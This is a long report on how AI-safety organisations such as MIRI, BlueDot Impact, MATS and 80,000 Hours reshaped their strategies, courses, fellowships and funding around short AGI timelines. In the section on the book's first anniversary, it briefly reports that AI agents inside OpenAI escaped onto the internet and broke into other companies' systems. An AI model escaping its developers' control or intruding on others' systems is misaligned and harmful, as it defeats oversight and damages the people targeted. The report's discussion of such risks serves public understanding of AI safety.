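In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or group builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list, and by June 2026 it was available in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese.

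Bestseller lists do not give the number of copies sold, and MIRI (2025) published no sales figure for the book when it reviewed the launch that December. It did report that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned, though MIRI had never counted on the book to make money.

MIRI acknowledged that the reviews were polarised. Some journalists called the book a must-read and others dismissed it. One of the most critical reviews came from Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers in the effective altruism movement. She found the book more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier writing, but thought they had not revised their argument enough to reflect what researchers had since learned from modern AI systems. MacAskill made a similar complaint.

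Collier also thought the argument needed a sudden leap in AI ability, and that the authors no longer properly defended this idea. If ability rises gradually, people may be able to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the danger does not depend on a leap, because even with a gradual rise there will be a first time that an AI is able to take over, and the safety methods have to work then. His reply leaves open how much people could learn beforehand, which is a large part of the disagreement.

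The launch also tested Duleba's strategy of speaking bluntly. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that some officials in Washington had agreed with their concerns but could not act unless many more joined them. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the book "clearly written and compelling". A retired three-star general and several former directors at the White House National Security Council also endorsed it.

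After publication, members of Congress told MIRI that the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. These responses are evidence that talk of extinction does not repel everyone in government. They don't show how many officials it did repel, because MIRI was reporting what its own supporters said, and people put off by the book's title have little reason to contact MIRI.

In December 2025, MIRI did not yet have an organised way to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. Its communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and doing this measurement was one of the jobs it still wanted to fill.

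### Drafting a treaty

While the book was meant to create demand for a halt, the governance team worked on how governments could carry one out. It published a tentative treaty alongside the book and a fuller draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, countries would limit the scale of AI training, restrict some kinds of research, and track AI chips to check that others were complying. The team had also compared a halt with three alternatives: light regulation, a single national project run by the United States, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. It thought that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

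Much of the later work concerned verification, since a government will not stop its own companies if it cannot tell whether its rivals have stopped theirs. In July 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team and researchers from the SPAR training programme published a project on limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so slow connections could prevent training while still letting people use existing models. Another post that summer offered a way to predict whether a "warning shot", an AI accident short of catastrophe, would lead to an effective response. The team also presented six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading academic meeting.

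This work is a better answer to the objection about skills than the book is, because MIRI's researchers could study chips without becoming lobbyists. MIRI also hired people with the experience it lacked, including a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council (Stewart, 2025).

By the end of 2025, the governance team had taken part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and the researcher Aaron Scher had been asked to brief scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General. MIRI could do less in Washington, partly because American law limits how much a charity may lobby.

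### Who paid for the new strategy

MIRI changed course without knowing whether donors would pay for the new work. It had not run a fundraiser since 2019, and at the end of 2024 it was living on large donations from 2020 and 2021. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, but did not know how many of the people who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communication and policy. Because the change risked losing their support, MIRI was probably not following its funders, as some groups may have done.

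A year later the institute had spent about $7.1 million and expected to have $10 million left. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted enough in reserve to cover two years' costs, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million for December 2025. The budget allotted more to outreach ($3.2 million) than to research ($2.3 million), and most of the research was now on governance. The rest was for operations.

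The fundraiser brought in about $1.8 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the first $1.6 million. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the target but the most MIRI had ever raised in this way, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, so many of MIRI's old supporters had accepted the change, although the figures exclude those who stopped giving.

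In early 2026, MIRI received two much larger gifts. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the original target, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz's gift alone was nearly three times what the fundraiser had produced, including matching funds. His gift came about two years after MIRI announced the pivot, so it cannot have caused the change, but it made the new strategy financially secure for several years.

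### A year after the book

MIRI used some of this security to experiment. In 2026 it started AI StopWatch, a daily AI news and commentary service that also covers subjects such as jobs and privacy. MIRI wrote in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) that it hoped readers who came for other subjects would become more open to its view of the long-term risks. Soares took part in a public debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed it by saying he supported a treaty banning superintelligence.

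On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the year in a post subtitled *One Year Closer*, which they introduced as a celebration of "still being alive and fighting". They noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January, but most of their opening review concerned what AI systems had done. Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. AI agents inside OpenAI had got out onto the internet in May, and by July they were breaking into other companies' systems. The public did not learn how serious this was until August.

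Politicians had recently begun to pay more attention. At a forum on AI and extinction on 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". By September he had proposed a bill to bar superintelligent models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a similar effort in Britain, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the subject. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican, heard testimony from Kokotajlo on the race to superintelligence, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*.

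MIRI and others had worked towards this for more than two years, but events may have contributed more than any of them. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the American government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had given much the same warning before without attracting such attention. MIRI's long campaign and the escaped agents may both have prepared people to take Coxon seriously, but the available evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

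The prediction that MIRI would probably fail to gain much political influence now looks less certain, since members of Congress have credited its book and some legislators want a ban on superintelligence. But MIRI has not come close to its actual objective. That September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules (Linford, 2026, *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists*). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for such rules. The United States and China had opened talks on AI safety, but these fell short of negotiating a halt.

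MIRI continued to argue for an agreement. In October it updated a memo that collects Chinese officials' statements in favour of international AI governance, to answer people who assume China would never take part. By November some of the debate among those who wanted a halt had shifted to whether one side should stop without waiting for the others.

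## Late 2024 onward: shorter courses and training programmes

Charities that train newcomers to AI safety had to decide how much preparation there was still time for. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free online courses on AI safety, went from courses lasting two or three months to courses that people could finish in a week. It cited faster AI progress as the reason for some of its changes, but not all. Fellowships, which pay people to do full-time research under a mentor, followed no single pattern.

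### BlueDot's first courses

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and became an organisation in August 2022. Its courses took about five hours a week for two or three months, or about 40 to 60 hours in all. BlueDot said it taught part-time because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to have demanding jobs already. When it launched, it wrote that its founders also thought people were more likely to change careers if they studied the material over a sustained period, alongside others considering the same move. In September 2024, the Tech Can't Save Us podcast episode *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* (2024) still described 12-week part-time courses.

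Three months later BlueDot ran a five-day introduction to transformative AI, from 2 to 6 December 2024. Participants spent three hours a day on it, or 15 hours in total, so it was a much smaller course rather than the old one at a faster pace. In *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course*, BlueDot told applicants that AI was evolving fast and that the need for capable people to shape it was growing.

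### What o3 was and what BlueDot did about it

BlueDot's first five-day course ended two weeks before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, so o3 can't have prompted the five-day format. BlueDot nevertheless later named o3 as the reason for redesigning its courses. Applications for another round, in Christmas week, closed the day before the announcement, according to the schedule in *AI Alignment Fast-Track* from AI Safety Fundamentals, which was BlueDot's name for its AI courses. The announcement may have encouraged BlueDot to keep using the format, since five-day courses then ran almost every week in January and early February 2025.

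o3 was a reasoning model, meaning that OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Such a model does better when it gets more computing time for each question, which gave developers a way to improve results without training a much larger model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. It had released a preview of o3's predecessor, o1, only three months before.

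The scores and the short gap between models suggested that progress was speeding up. In January 2025 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote that AI was improving at tasks that take experts several hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, according to *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025), a guide for student organisers. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub cited o3's results on hard science questions when it advertised its accelerated programme, the *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, and told applicants that AI might reshape the world "potentially within just years".

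BlueDot Impact responded to o3 mainly by widening what it taught. It wrote that the model had caught even experts off guard, and that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. It interviewed more than 50 experts about questions such as how soon AI would pose major risks and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts suggested conflicting strategies. People who worried most about malicious users leaned towards central government control of AI training, but people who worried most about concentrated power wanted many groups to train AI while society became more resilient.

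BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" instead of choosing between these strategies. The principle is to use several safeguards, as nuclear reactors do, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. For BlueDot, this meant training people for five kinds of work: preventing the training of dangerous AI, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what AI systems can do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to a world with AGI. It planned a two-hour introduction, four foundation courses and a set of advanced programmes, to launch from late 2025.

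Besides faster progress, BlueDot Impact had another reason for the redesign. It had realised it wasn't sure what people needed to work on for AI to go well, which made it hard to decide what to teach. It looked for an existing plan that was feasible and would be enough if everyone carried it out, but found none. BlueDot would have had this problem even if it had expected AGI in 2050.

### Twenty-five hours, in a week or in five

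BlueDot recommends that most people start with its AGI strategy course. It takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks, with the same content at both speeds. Each day or week, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material online with about eight others and a facilitator, according to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*. The part-time option lets people with demanding jobs take part.

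In its course list, BlueDot Impact recommends following the strategy course with a 30-hour course on technical safety and then a 30-hour project. This full route into technical work takes 85 hours, more than the old course required, but participants can now cover the basics within a week and decide sooner whether to go on.

BlueDot's growth began before the five-day courses. It taught 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*. By the end of 2023 it had automated enough of its administration to launch a course every month instead of every four or five months. In late 2026 it reported that it had trained 12,000 people in total.

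It is much harder to tell how many of them went on to do useful work. In 2025 BlueDot estimated that about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 graduates had "high-impact jobs", but it didn't explain how it counted them or which jobs qualified. BlueDot had designed the courses for people who already had serious jobs, so some of the 1,000 may have held those jobs before enrolling.

BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months of finishing a course, again without giving a method. Across all its 10,000 or more alumni, that would be at least 2,500 people. BlueDot says on the same web page that "only a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well. Either its graduates make up a very large part of the field, or "impactful" covers much more than AI safety. Neither figure shows how many graduates would have found such work without the course.

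### Starting organisations and giving grants

In autumn 2025 BlueDot began trying to create jobs as well as fill them. It invited seven people to its office, who expected an in-person version of the strategy course. On the first day BlueDot decided to run something closer to a start-up incubator, aiming to produce at least one pair of co-founders. BlueDot reported that by the end of that day it was clear no two participants would start anything together, though the group wrote six plans for dealing with particular problems. It scheduled a second attempt for November, with stricter selection.

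BlueDot Impact's stated reason was that more people wanted to work on AI safety than existing organisations could absorb. Longer timelines would not remove that problem, and training people faster would make it worse. Still, BlueDot's *Startup studio* set a target for 2030. It estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and called for 100,000 by that year. To get there, the field would have to more than double every year, a rate several times the effective altruism movement's historical growth. BlueDot also began recruiting experienced entrepreneurs rather than junior people. Its first project for them was a stockpile of reusable respirators, so that essential workers could keep food and power supplies going in an engineered pandemic.

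BlueDot's first 77 rapid grants totalled just over $50,000 and mostly paid for computing, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. BlueDot then raised the limit to $10,000 and aimed to decide within about five working days. By November 2026, the limit was $20,000 and BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, according to its *Rapid Grants*. A separate scheme had given 84 people an average of about $63,000 each to move into the field full-time.

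BlueDot Impact said it expanded its small grants because they had succeeded, and did not mention timelines. It did cite the pace of AI when describing its wider work to job applicants, telling them that training alone was not enough and that the gap between the speed of AI progress and the growth of the safety workforce was "the most dangerous mismatch of our time". New money mattered too, since BlueDot raised $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025.

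### What a shorter preparation is worth

Suppose a newcomer needs 18 months of training to become useful, and AI will make human researchers obsolete in 24 months. Training them yields six months of work. A programme that cuts the training to 12 months yields 12 months of work, so it is worth choosing even if its graduates are only a little more than half as productive as those of the longer programme.

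The doubling depends on knowing the deadline. If AGI instead has the same chance of arriving each month, and an even chance of arriving within 24 months, the newcomer can expect about 20.6 months of useful work after the longer preparation and 24.5 after the shorter one. Saving six months then adds only 19%, and the faster programme is worse if its graduates are less than 84% as productive as those of the longer one. Somebody who treats a median forecast as a deadline will therefore accept too much loss of quality.

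BlueDot's change also saves much less than six months. Finishing a course in one week instead of twelve saves about two and a half months, which adds 42% to the newcomer's useful work if the deadline is fixed and 8% if it is uncertain. These gains assume that the newcomer can start the next step immediately. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, closed applications for its winter 2027 programme on 6 September 2026, and the programme starts about 19 weeks later, on 19 January, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

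Mentoring also takes up researchers' time. If training the newcomer takes three months of an equally productive researcher's time, the field gains three months of work from the slower programme in the fixed-deadline example instead of six. Graduates also need jobs to go to, and a graduate who takes the only vacancy from an equally good applicant adds nothing to the field. BlueDot reported in *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* that the more than ten hiring managers it asked wanted people who could lead work independently and start contributing at once.

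Some people need far less than 18 months. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 2025, and several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired for roles other than technical research (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). A one-week course is therefore much more useful to an experienced civil servant or operations manager, who lacks only knowledge of AI, than to a student who still has to learn how to do research.

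### Fellowships became shorter and longer

Anthropic's fellowship is the clearest case of a programme becoming shorter. In December 2024, the company announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would each aim to produce a research paper. By January 2026, it was taking applications for four-month places. Anthropic has given no reason for the change. Shorter terms let a company take more groups each year, and in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, Rumage (2026) attributed the repeated cohorts to the programme's success. More than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026.

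The shorter term may have reduced fellows' output, but the figures are inconclusive. According to Rumage, more than 80% of the first group produced papers, while Anthropic reports that over 65% of all fellows have published work. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the programme's length may not explain the lower figure. More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic.

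The MATS fellowship lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026 and 10 in autumn, and will last 12 again in winter. MATS added the autumn round to train more people, going from two fellowships a year to three. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months, MATS reported, so the typical stay is well over half a year.

In August 2026 MATS also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, and it plans to accept up to 30 residents a year. MATS explained that basic problems, such as overseeing AI systems whose work is too complex for people to review, often need years of concentrated effort. Someone who starts a two-year residency in early 2027 will finish in early 2029, by which time many in the field expect AI to be doing most AI research. MATS evidently thinks long projects are still worth starting, or that residents will produce something useful along the way.

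The Berkeley research centre Constellation used to offer projects of three to six months through its Astra Fellowship, and the 2026 fellowship lasts five, according to *Astra Fellowship* (2026). Short timelines do not seem to have pushed every programme to hurry, since Astra did not choose three months and MATS started a two-year residency. The programmes have shortened introductory teaching more consistently than research training.

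### Whether there is still time to recruit

Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving argued that field-building remains badly underrated, because someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. When a reader asked whether short timelines should change this, Bergal replied that they weakened the case for working with high-school students, but that many other people, including some undergraduates, had begun doing useful work within a year of getting involved.

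Another reader expected AI to beat top experts at virtually everything by 2028, and guessed that about half of the people who started in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that people in AI safety have little of their impact through research, and do more good by helping others understand the danger. The first reader agreed that their own argument applied much less to policy and communication. That leaves a strong case for recruiting people who can explain or negotiate, and a weaker one for training technical researchers from scratch.

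Bergal's evidence comes mostly from before the period of short timelines. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% listed a programme her team funded as one of the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Five people, or 2%, named the online course that BlueDot's founders ran, though BlueDot was far smaller then. Bergal warned that the sample was not representative, because her team had found some respondents through the programmes themselves. She added that people may have been more inclined to name a programme because its funder was asking.

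Student organisers disagree about how quickly a beginner can contribute. *The Short Timelines Strategy* advised them to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an effect within two or three years, and to steer other technical students towards governance. One commenter objected that people with little experience had often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates might be the better choice over two years. Another regretted much of the time they had spent starting a student club, because direct work had achieved more.

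Organisers of the Georgia Tech group wrote in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (2025) that they had decided, "partially due to timelines", to spend less time teaching new undergraduates and more time assembling strong research teams. They also expected the undergraduates to learn those skills elsewhere. An organiser at the University of Chicago replied that a first research project could save a beginner about a year, but that the whole path to a job at a good research organisation still took three years or more.

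Bergal and the Chicago organiser can both be right, because Bergal was describing the quickest cases and the organiser very junior students. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, but this doesn't settle the question, because MATS selects people who were already promising, and alumni may have jobs in the field without having contributed anything yet.

Recruitment could also shorten the time available for safety work if the people it trains go on to make AI more capable. According to a reply to this worry on behalf of MATS, the programme had eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capabilities role. Bergal thought so many people and so much money were already going into AI that new recruits would speed it up very little.

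The Chicago organiser gave short timelines a much lower probability than most organisers did, and suspected that this had influenced the argument. But the organiser thought student groups should plan for AGI being at least five years away even if they believed it would probably come sooner, because they can make the most difference if it is that far away. Three students who wanted to have an effect sooner had already dropped out of the university.

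## 2025: 80,000 Hours narrows its careers advice to AGI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, and would do little or no further research on careers in unrelated fields. It gave short timelines as its first reason. Many people who had referred others to the charity for advice on global health or animal welfare were dismayed, including some who agreed that AI was the most important problem.

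### A charity that compared causes

80,000 Hours takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. MacAskill co-founded it in 2011, and for most of its history it compared problems as different as factory farming, pandemics and nuclear war. It asked how important each problem was, how much progress more work would bring, and how many people were already working on it. It had ranked risks from AI first since 2016, but some of its teams followed this ranking more closely than others. The advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI, for example, while the podcast covered many subjects.

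The decision mattered to people with no interest in AI because of 80,000 Hours' size. Its website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and its job board published about 5,500 vacancies that year, according to its review of 2023 to mid-2025 (80,000 Hours, 2025). In the 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a larger share than for any other factor.

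### The reasons it gave

On 20 March, 80,000 Hours and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, published *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them. The charity also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which was its first priority.

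In a comment, Bowerman said the charity mostly used Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system that does at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. But some of the evidence in the announcement was a forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, which used easier criteria. A reader named David Mathers objected that an AI could meet those criteria without being able to do a job. The AI would have to pass some tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a human, but it would not have to work coherently for days or weeks.

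Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. Another staff member said the Metaculus date was about 2057 in March 2022 and had moved up to 2030 three years later. That change is good evidence that forecasters were expecting much faster progress, but weaker evidence of when AI will be able to replace half of skilled adults.

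Both published versions of the announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030, but 80,000 Hours edited the one on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, after January 2026 to read "within the next decade". It explained in a note that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above 50%. Anyone who reads only the website's main text will therefore think that 80,000 Hours narrowed its work based on a vaguer forecast than it had at the time.

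80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service, which suggested candidates to employers, in January 2021 because advising individuals looked like better value. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because its staff thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon and so preferred programmes with quicker results. It also knew more potential candidates by then, and there were more jobs to fill.

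Changes in leadership also partly explain the timing of the wider change. After FTX collapsed, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours left to run its parent organisation, and the charity had interim leaders until Bowerman took over in January 2024. During that period, it found it difficult to make ambitious long-term plans.

Short timelines do much more to explain why 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice than why it chose AI. It had already ranked AI first for nine years, and probably still would have if it had expected AGI in 2050. But with that much time, it could have kept up its other subjects while it gradually hired more writers.

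### What changed, programme by programme

80,000 Hours cut its work on other causes most where that work competed with AI for staff time. An article on global health takes a writer away from AI for weeks, while adding a global health job to the job board takes very little time.

80,000 Hours told readers to expect no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently. Its writers produced new guides on catastrophic misuse of AI, the risk that someone would use AI to seize power, and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what society does. The organization still went ahead with a new edition of its general career guide, which was nearly ready and had a publisher. The edition, planned for May 2026, gained two chapters on AI.

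In 2024, about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes focused on AI, and 80,000 Hours expected that share to rise to about 80% over the next two years. If it kept releasing 38 episodes a year, about eight would cover other topics, down from 26. One listener said a single episode about insects seemed to have drawn a lot of interest to insect welfare, and guessed that most people who acted on such episodes would not otherwise have worked on AI.

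The podcast's audience still grew, from about 375,000 hours of listening and watching in 2024 to an annual rate of 560,000 by June 2025. The focus on AI can't fully explain the growth, because the team had switched to video interviews in late 2024 and the podcast had already set a monthly record in March 2025, when the new strategy had just come out.

In mid-2024, before the announcement, 80,000 Hours had also decided to make documentary-style videos. Its channel, AI in Context, launched in July 2025 with a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*. The film had more than three million views in its first month and over ten million by May 2026. By the time of the 2025 review, people had spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mainly because of the videos. The charity had not yet decided how to measure the video programme's success, and view counts don't show how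 many viewers changed career.

Advising changed less because it already favoured AI. 80,000 Hours raised its standard for accepting applicants, which reduced calls by about 20%, and began offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon.

The job board kept listing vacancies in other fields, but it set a higher bar for them and put less effort into finding them. In its *Half-year update* on late 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that a survey of 91 employers had revealed about 181 placements it had not known about. The board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates for the 45 employers who gave usable answers. It also sent more weak applicants than in 2024, though employers' median satisfaction was still 8 out of 10.

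Headhunting grew fastest, from 129 searches in all of 2024 to 100 in the second quarter of 2025 alone, after 80,000 Hours used a language model to cut the staff time for a search from between two and five hours to as little as five minutes. It later put more effort into searches in which a person refines the model's list, because it decided that a few excellent searches for the best organisations were worth more than many good ones. De Santis reports in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles* that by August 2026 80,000 Hours was running 187 searches a quarter for 79 organisations and had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. About half of the people employers eventually hired for these roles had never been in its database.

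The forty placements are better evidence of an effect on careers than the ten million views. In 15 of the early 2025 cases, the employer had not been considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied. 80,000 Hours has not published an estimate of how many more people went into AI safety because it narrowed its focus, and it warned that its 2025 review was more positive than a longer one would have been.

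80,000 Hours grew from about 37 full-time staff and contractors in 2024 to 50 staff in early 2026. In a May 2026 recruitment post, it said it hoped to grow much more, and one of its staff told a reader that not growing earlier had probably been a mistake. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million a year because its advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough.

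### Whether the AI work needed a new name

In one of the most popular replies to the announcement, a forum user called Rockwell said the new direction was valuable but wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name and keep at least a small version of its general service. The charity had spent thirteen years earning trust and a high place in search results, which smaller groups could not quickly replace.

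Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours replied that a separate website was still possible, but the charity first had to decide what to do with the staff and website it had. The existing site did not convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who ran the website, added that a new organisation would take a lot of work and time, and a new site would have to build an audience.

Whichever careers service didn't keep the 80,000 Hours name, AI or general, would have to start again. If 80,000 Hours was right about timelines, a delay of two or three years would hurt an AI careers service more than a general one, so it made sense to give the established name to the AI work. This argument is much weaker for someone who expects AGI in 2045 or thinks malaria and factory farming are just as urgent.

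In the end, 80,000 Hours kept its general name and continued to describe itself as neutral between causes. A reader who had translated its career guide into French had asked it to. He had found the charity while looking for ways to do good through his work, and was quite sure he would have ignored a site about AI. He later came to see threats to humanity's survival as a top priority and donated more to AI than to any other area. Another reader worried that a broad brand would discourage competitors, because people would assume that 80,000 Hours still covered careers in global health.

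### The loss of a way in to other causes

Zach Groff was disappointed too, although he worked on AI full-time and thought it was probably the most pressing problem. He cited survey results in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have joined if the movement had not worked on their preferred cause. For most of them, that cause was not a threat to humanity's survival. An organisation that attracts people who want to do good in general would lose some of them by concentrating on AI.

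Noah Birnbaum, who helped run a student group at the University of Chicago, wrote that the group would probably stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice. Its organisers had already felt uncomfortable presenting 80,000 Hours as a service for every cause, knowing how much it favoured AI. Neel Nanda, another commenter, thought the announcement was an improvement because people could now make an informed choice about whether to use the service.

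Staff at 80,000 Hours mostly accepted that the change would bring some loss. Koehler thought the audience might shrink but hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who would be motivated by urgency. Bowerman wrote that the charity's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Nick Laing, a critic who was also worried about people working on global health, replied that the charity played an enormous role in bringing people into effective altruism, whether it meant to or not.

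Groff also questioned whether the forecasts justified such a large change. He wrote that timelines had shortened, but that the case for AGI threatening humanity's survival had not obviously become stronger. He thought putting this threat above all other causes required longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral priorities. It might even require "fanaticism", which means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else. Koehler answered that the risk from AGI was high enough to deserve priority without fanaticism, though one might have to care somewhat about future people.

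An earlier date for AGI makes work on AI more urgent only if the danger is substantial. 80,000 Hours had considered the danger substantial since 2016, so new forecasts could reasonably change its plans. Groff's doubts were about ethics and the size of the risk, so the forecasts gave him much less reason to accept that a general organisation should concentrate on one cause.

Geoffrey Miller criticized the plan from the opposite direction. He saw no credible way for AGI to go well, and thought 80,000 Hours had done harm by encouraging idealistic young people to join AI companies. He wanted it to campaign for a complete stop. A staff member replied that working out how a pause could succeed fell within the new strategy. They were less pessimistic than Miller about AGI, but more pessimistic about getting the whole world to stop.

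### Nuclear and biological risks when AGI is near

Rockwell had another objection, which applies even if AGI is five years away. The world would then need people who have spent their careers on nuclear weapons or pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believe the forecasts. A careers service that pays less attention to them could make the period around AGI more dangerous.

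Fenwick largely agreed. 80,000 Hours was choosing its work by how much it would help AI go better, so it could include nuclear or biological work that wasn't explicitly about AI. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, also considered both fields relevant to a world with short timelines. But 80,000 Hours had left some of this work to others in its announcement, which invited somebody else to start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security "outside where they intersect with AI".

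By May 2026, 80,000 Hours' strategy named AI-enabled biological risks, power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentrations of human power among its main concerns (80,000 Hours, 2026). Its examples did not include nuclear war. This focus suits a charity that recruits people better than it addresses Rockwell's concern, which was about experts already in their jobs. Another commenter pointed out that people already on a good path had never been 80,000 Hours' main audience.

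### Complaints about consultation

In *80000 hours pivots to AI*, a forum user wrote that, as far as they knew, 80,000 Hours had not consulted the public or warned anyone about the change. They accepted that the organization might not owe people either, but thought this seemed inconsistent with the openness that effective altruism values. A more sympathetic commenter also wished there had been more notice.

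Chana Messinger, who had recently joined to run the video programme, said that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the idea for more than a year. This counters the criticism that the charity acted rashly, but it also means that the charity had time to consult the student groups and other charities that relied on it. Laing objected mostly to the tone. He called the announcement insensitive and thought it left out the most serious downsides, such as fewer people finding the movement. Bowerman apologised for the hurt, and Koehler, who had reviewed the text, wished she had done more to show that the charity had considered the downsides.

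### What would change its mind

80,000 Hours promised to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong. It said it might reconsider in response to news about the likely course of AI or evidence about how much it was achieving under the new plan. It would review its specific goals after 2025, but would need fairly strong reasons to change the overall direction.

This was too vague for untanglerfish, another forum user, who wanted a public commitment to return to the original focus if short timelines turned out to be wrong. The condition might be AI investment falling below a stated amount, or AI models failing to pass a particular test by 2030. Such a promise would reassure people working on other causes that AI safety was not taking over the movement permanently.

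80,000 Hours did not name a date or a threshold in the announcement. In its 2026 strategy, it said its work would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but again gave no measure of when that would be. In the same document, it called it likely that AI would be able to do most economically valuable thinking work by 2040. The charity explained that this was a cautious date, chosen so that the page would not need frequent updating, rather than its current forecast. By then it had moved its AGI forecast somewhat later but had not reversed the strategy.

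A good condition for reversing the narrowing would have been hard to write. Mathers's objection to Metaculus shows that a system might pass a chosen test without being AGI, and a badly chosen test could also make 80,000 Hours reverse too soon. If AGI came late, that would undermine only part of its reasoning, since it ranked AI first long before it expected AGI by 2030. But it could have promised to reconsider the narrowing, rather than the ranking, if AGI still looked ten years away in 2030. That promise would have committed it to little and helped other charities decide whether to build a permanent replacement.

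Håkon Harnes, another commenter, asked what would happen to the charity's reputation if AI progress levelled off. Koehler admitted that its reputation might suffer and that this would probably reduce 80,000 Hours' impact, but she said slower progress would be better for the world. She expected that she would still feel good about having stated uncertain views honestly.

### Who took over the other causes

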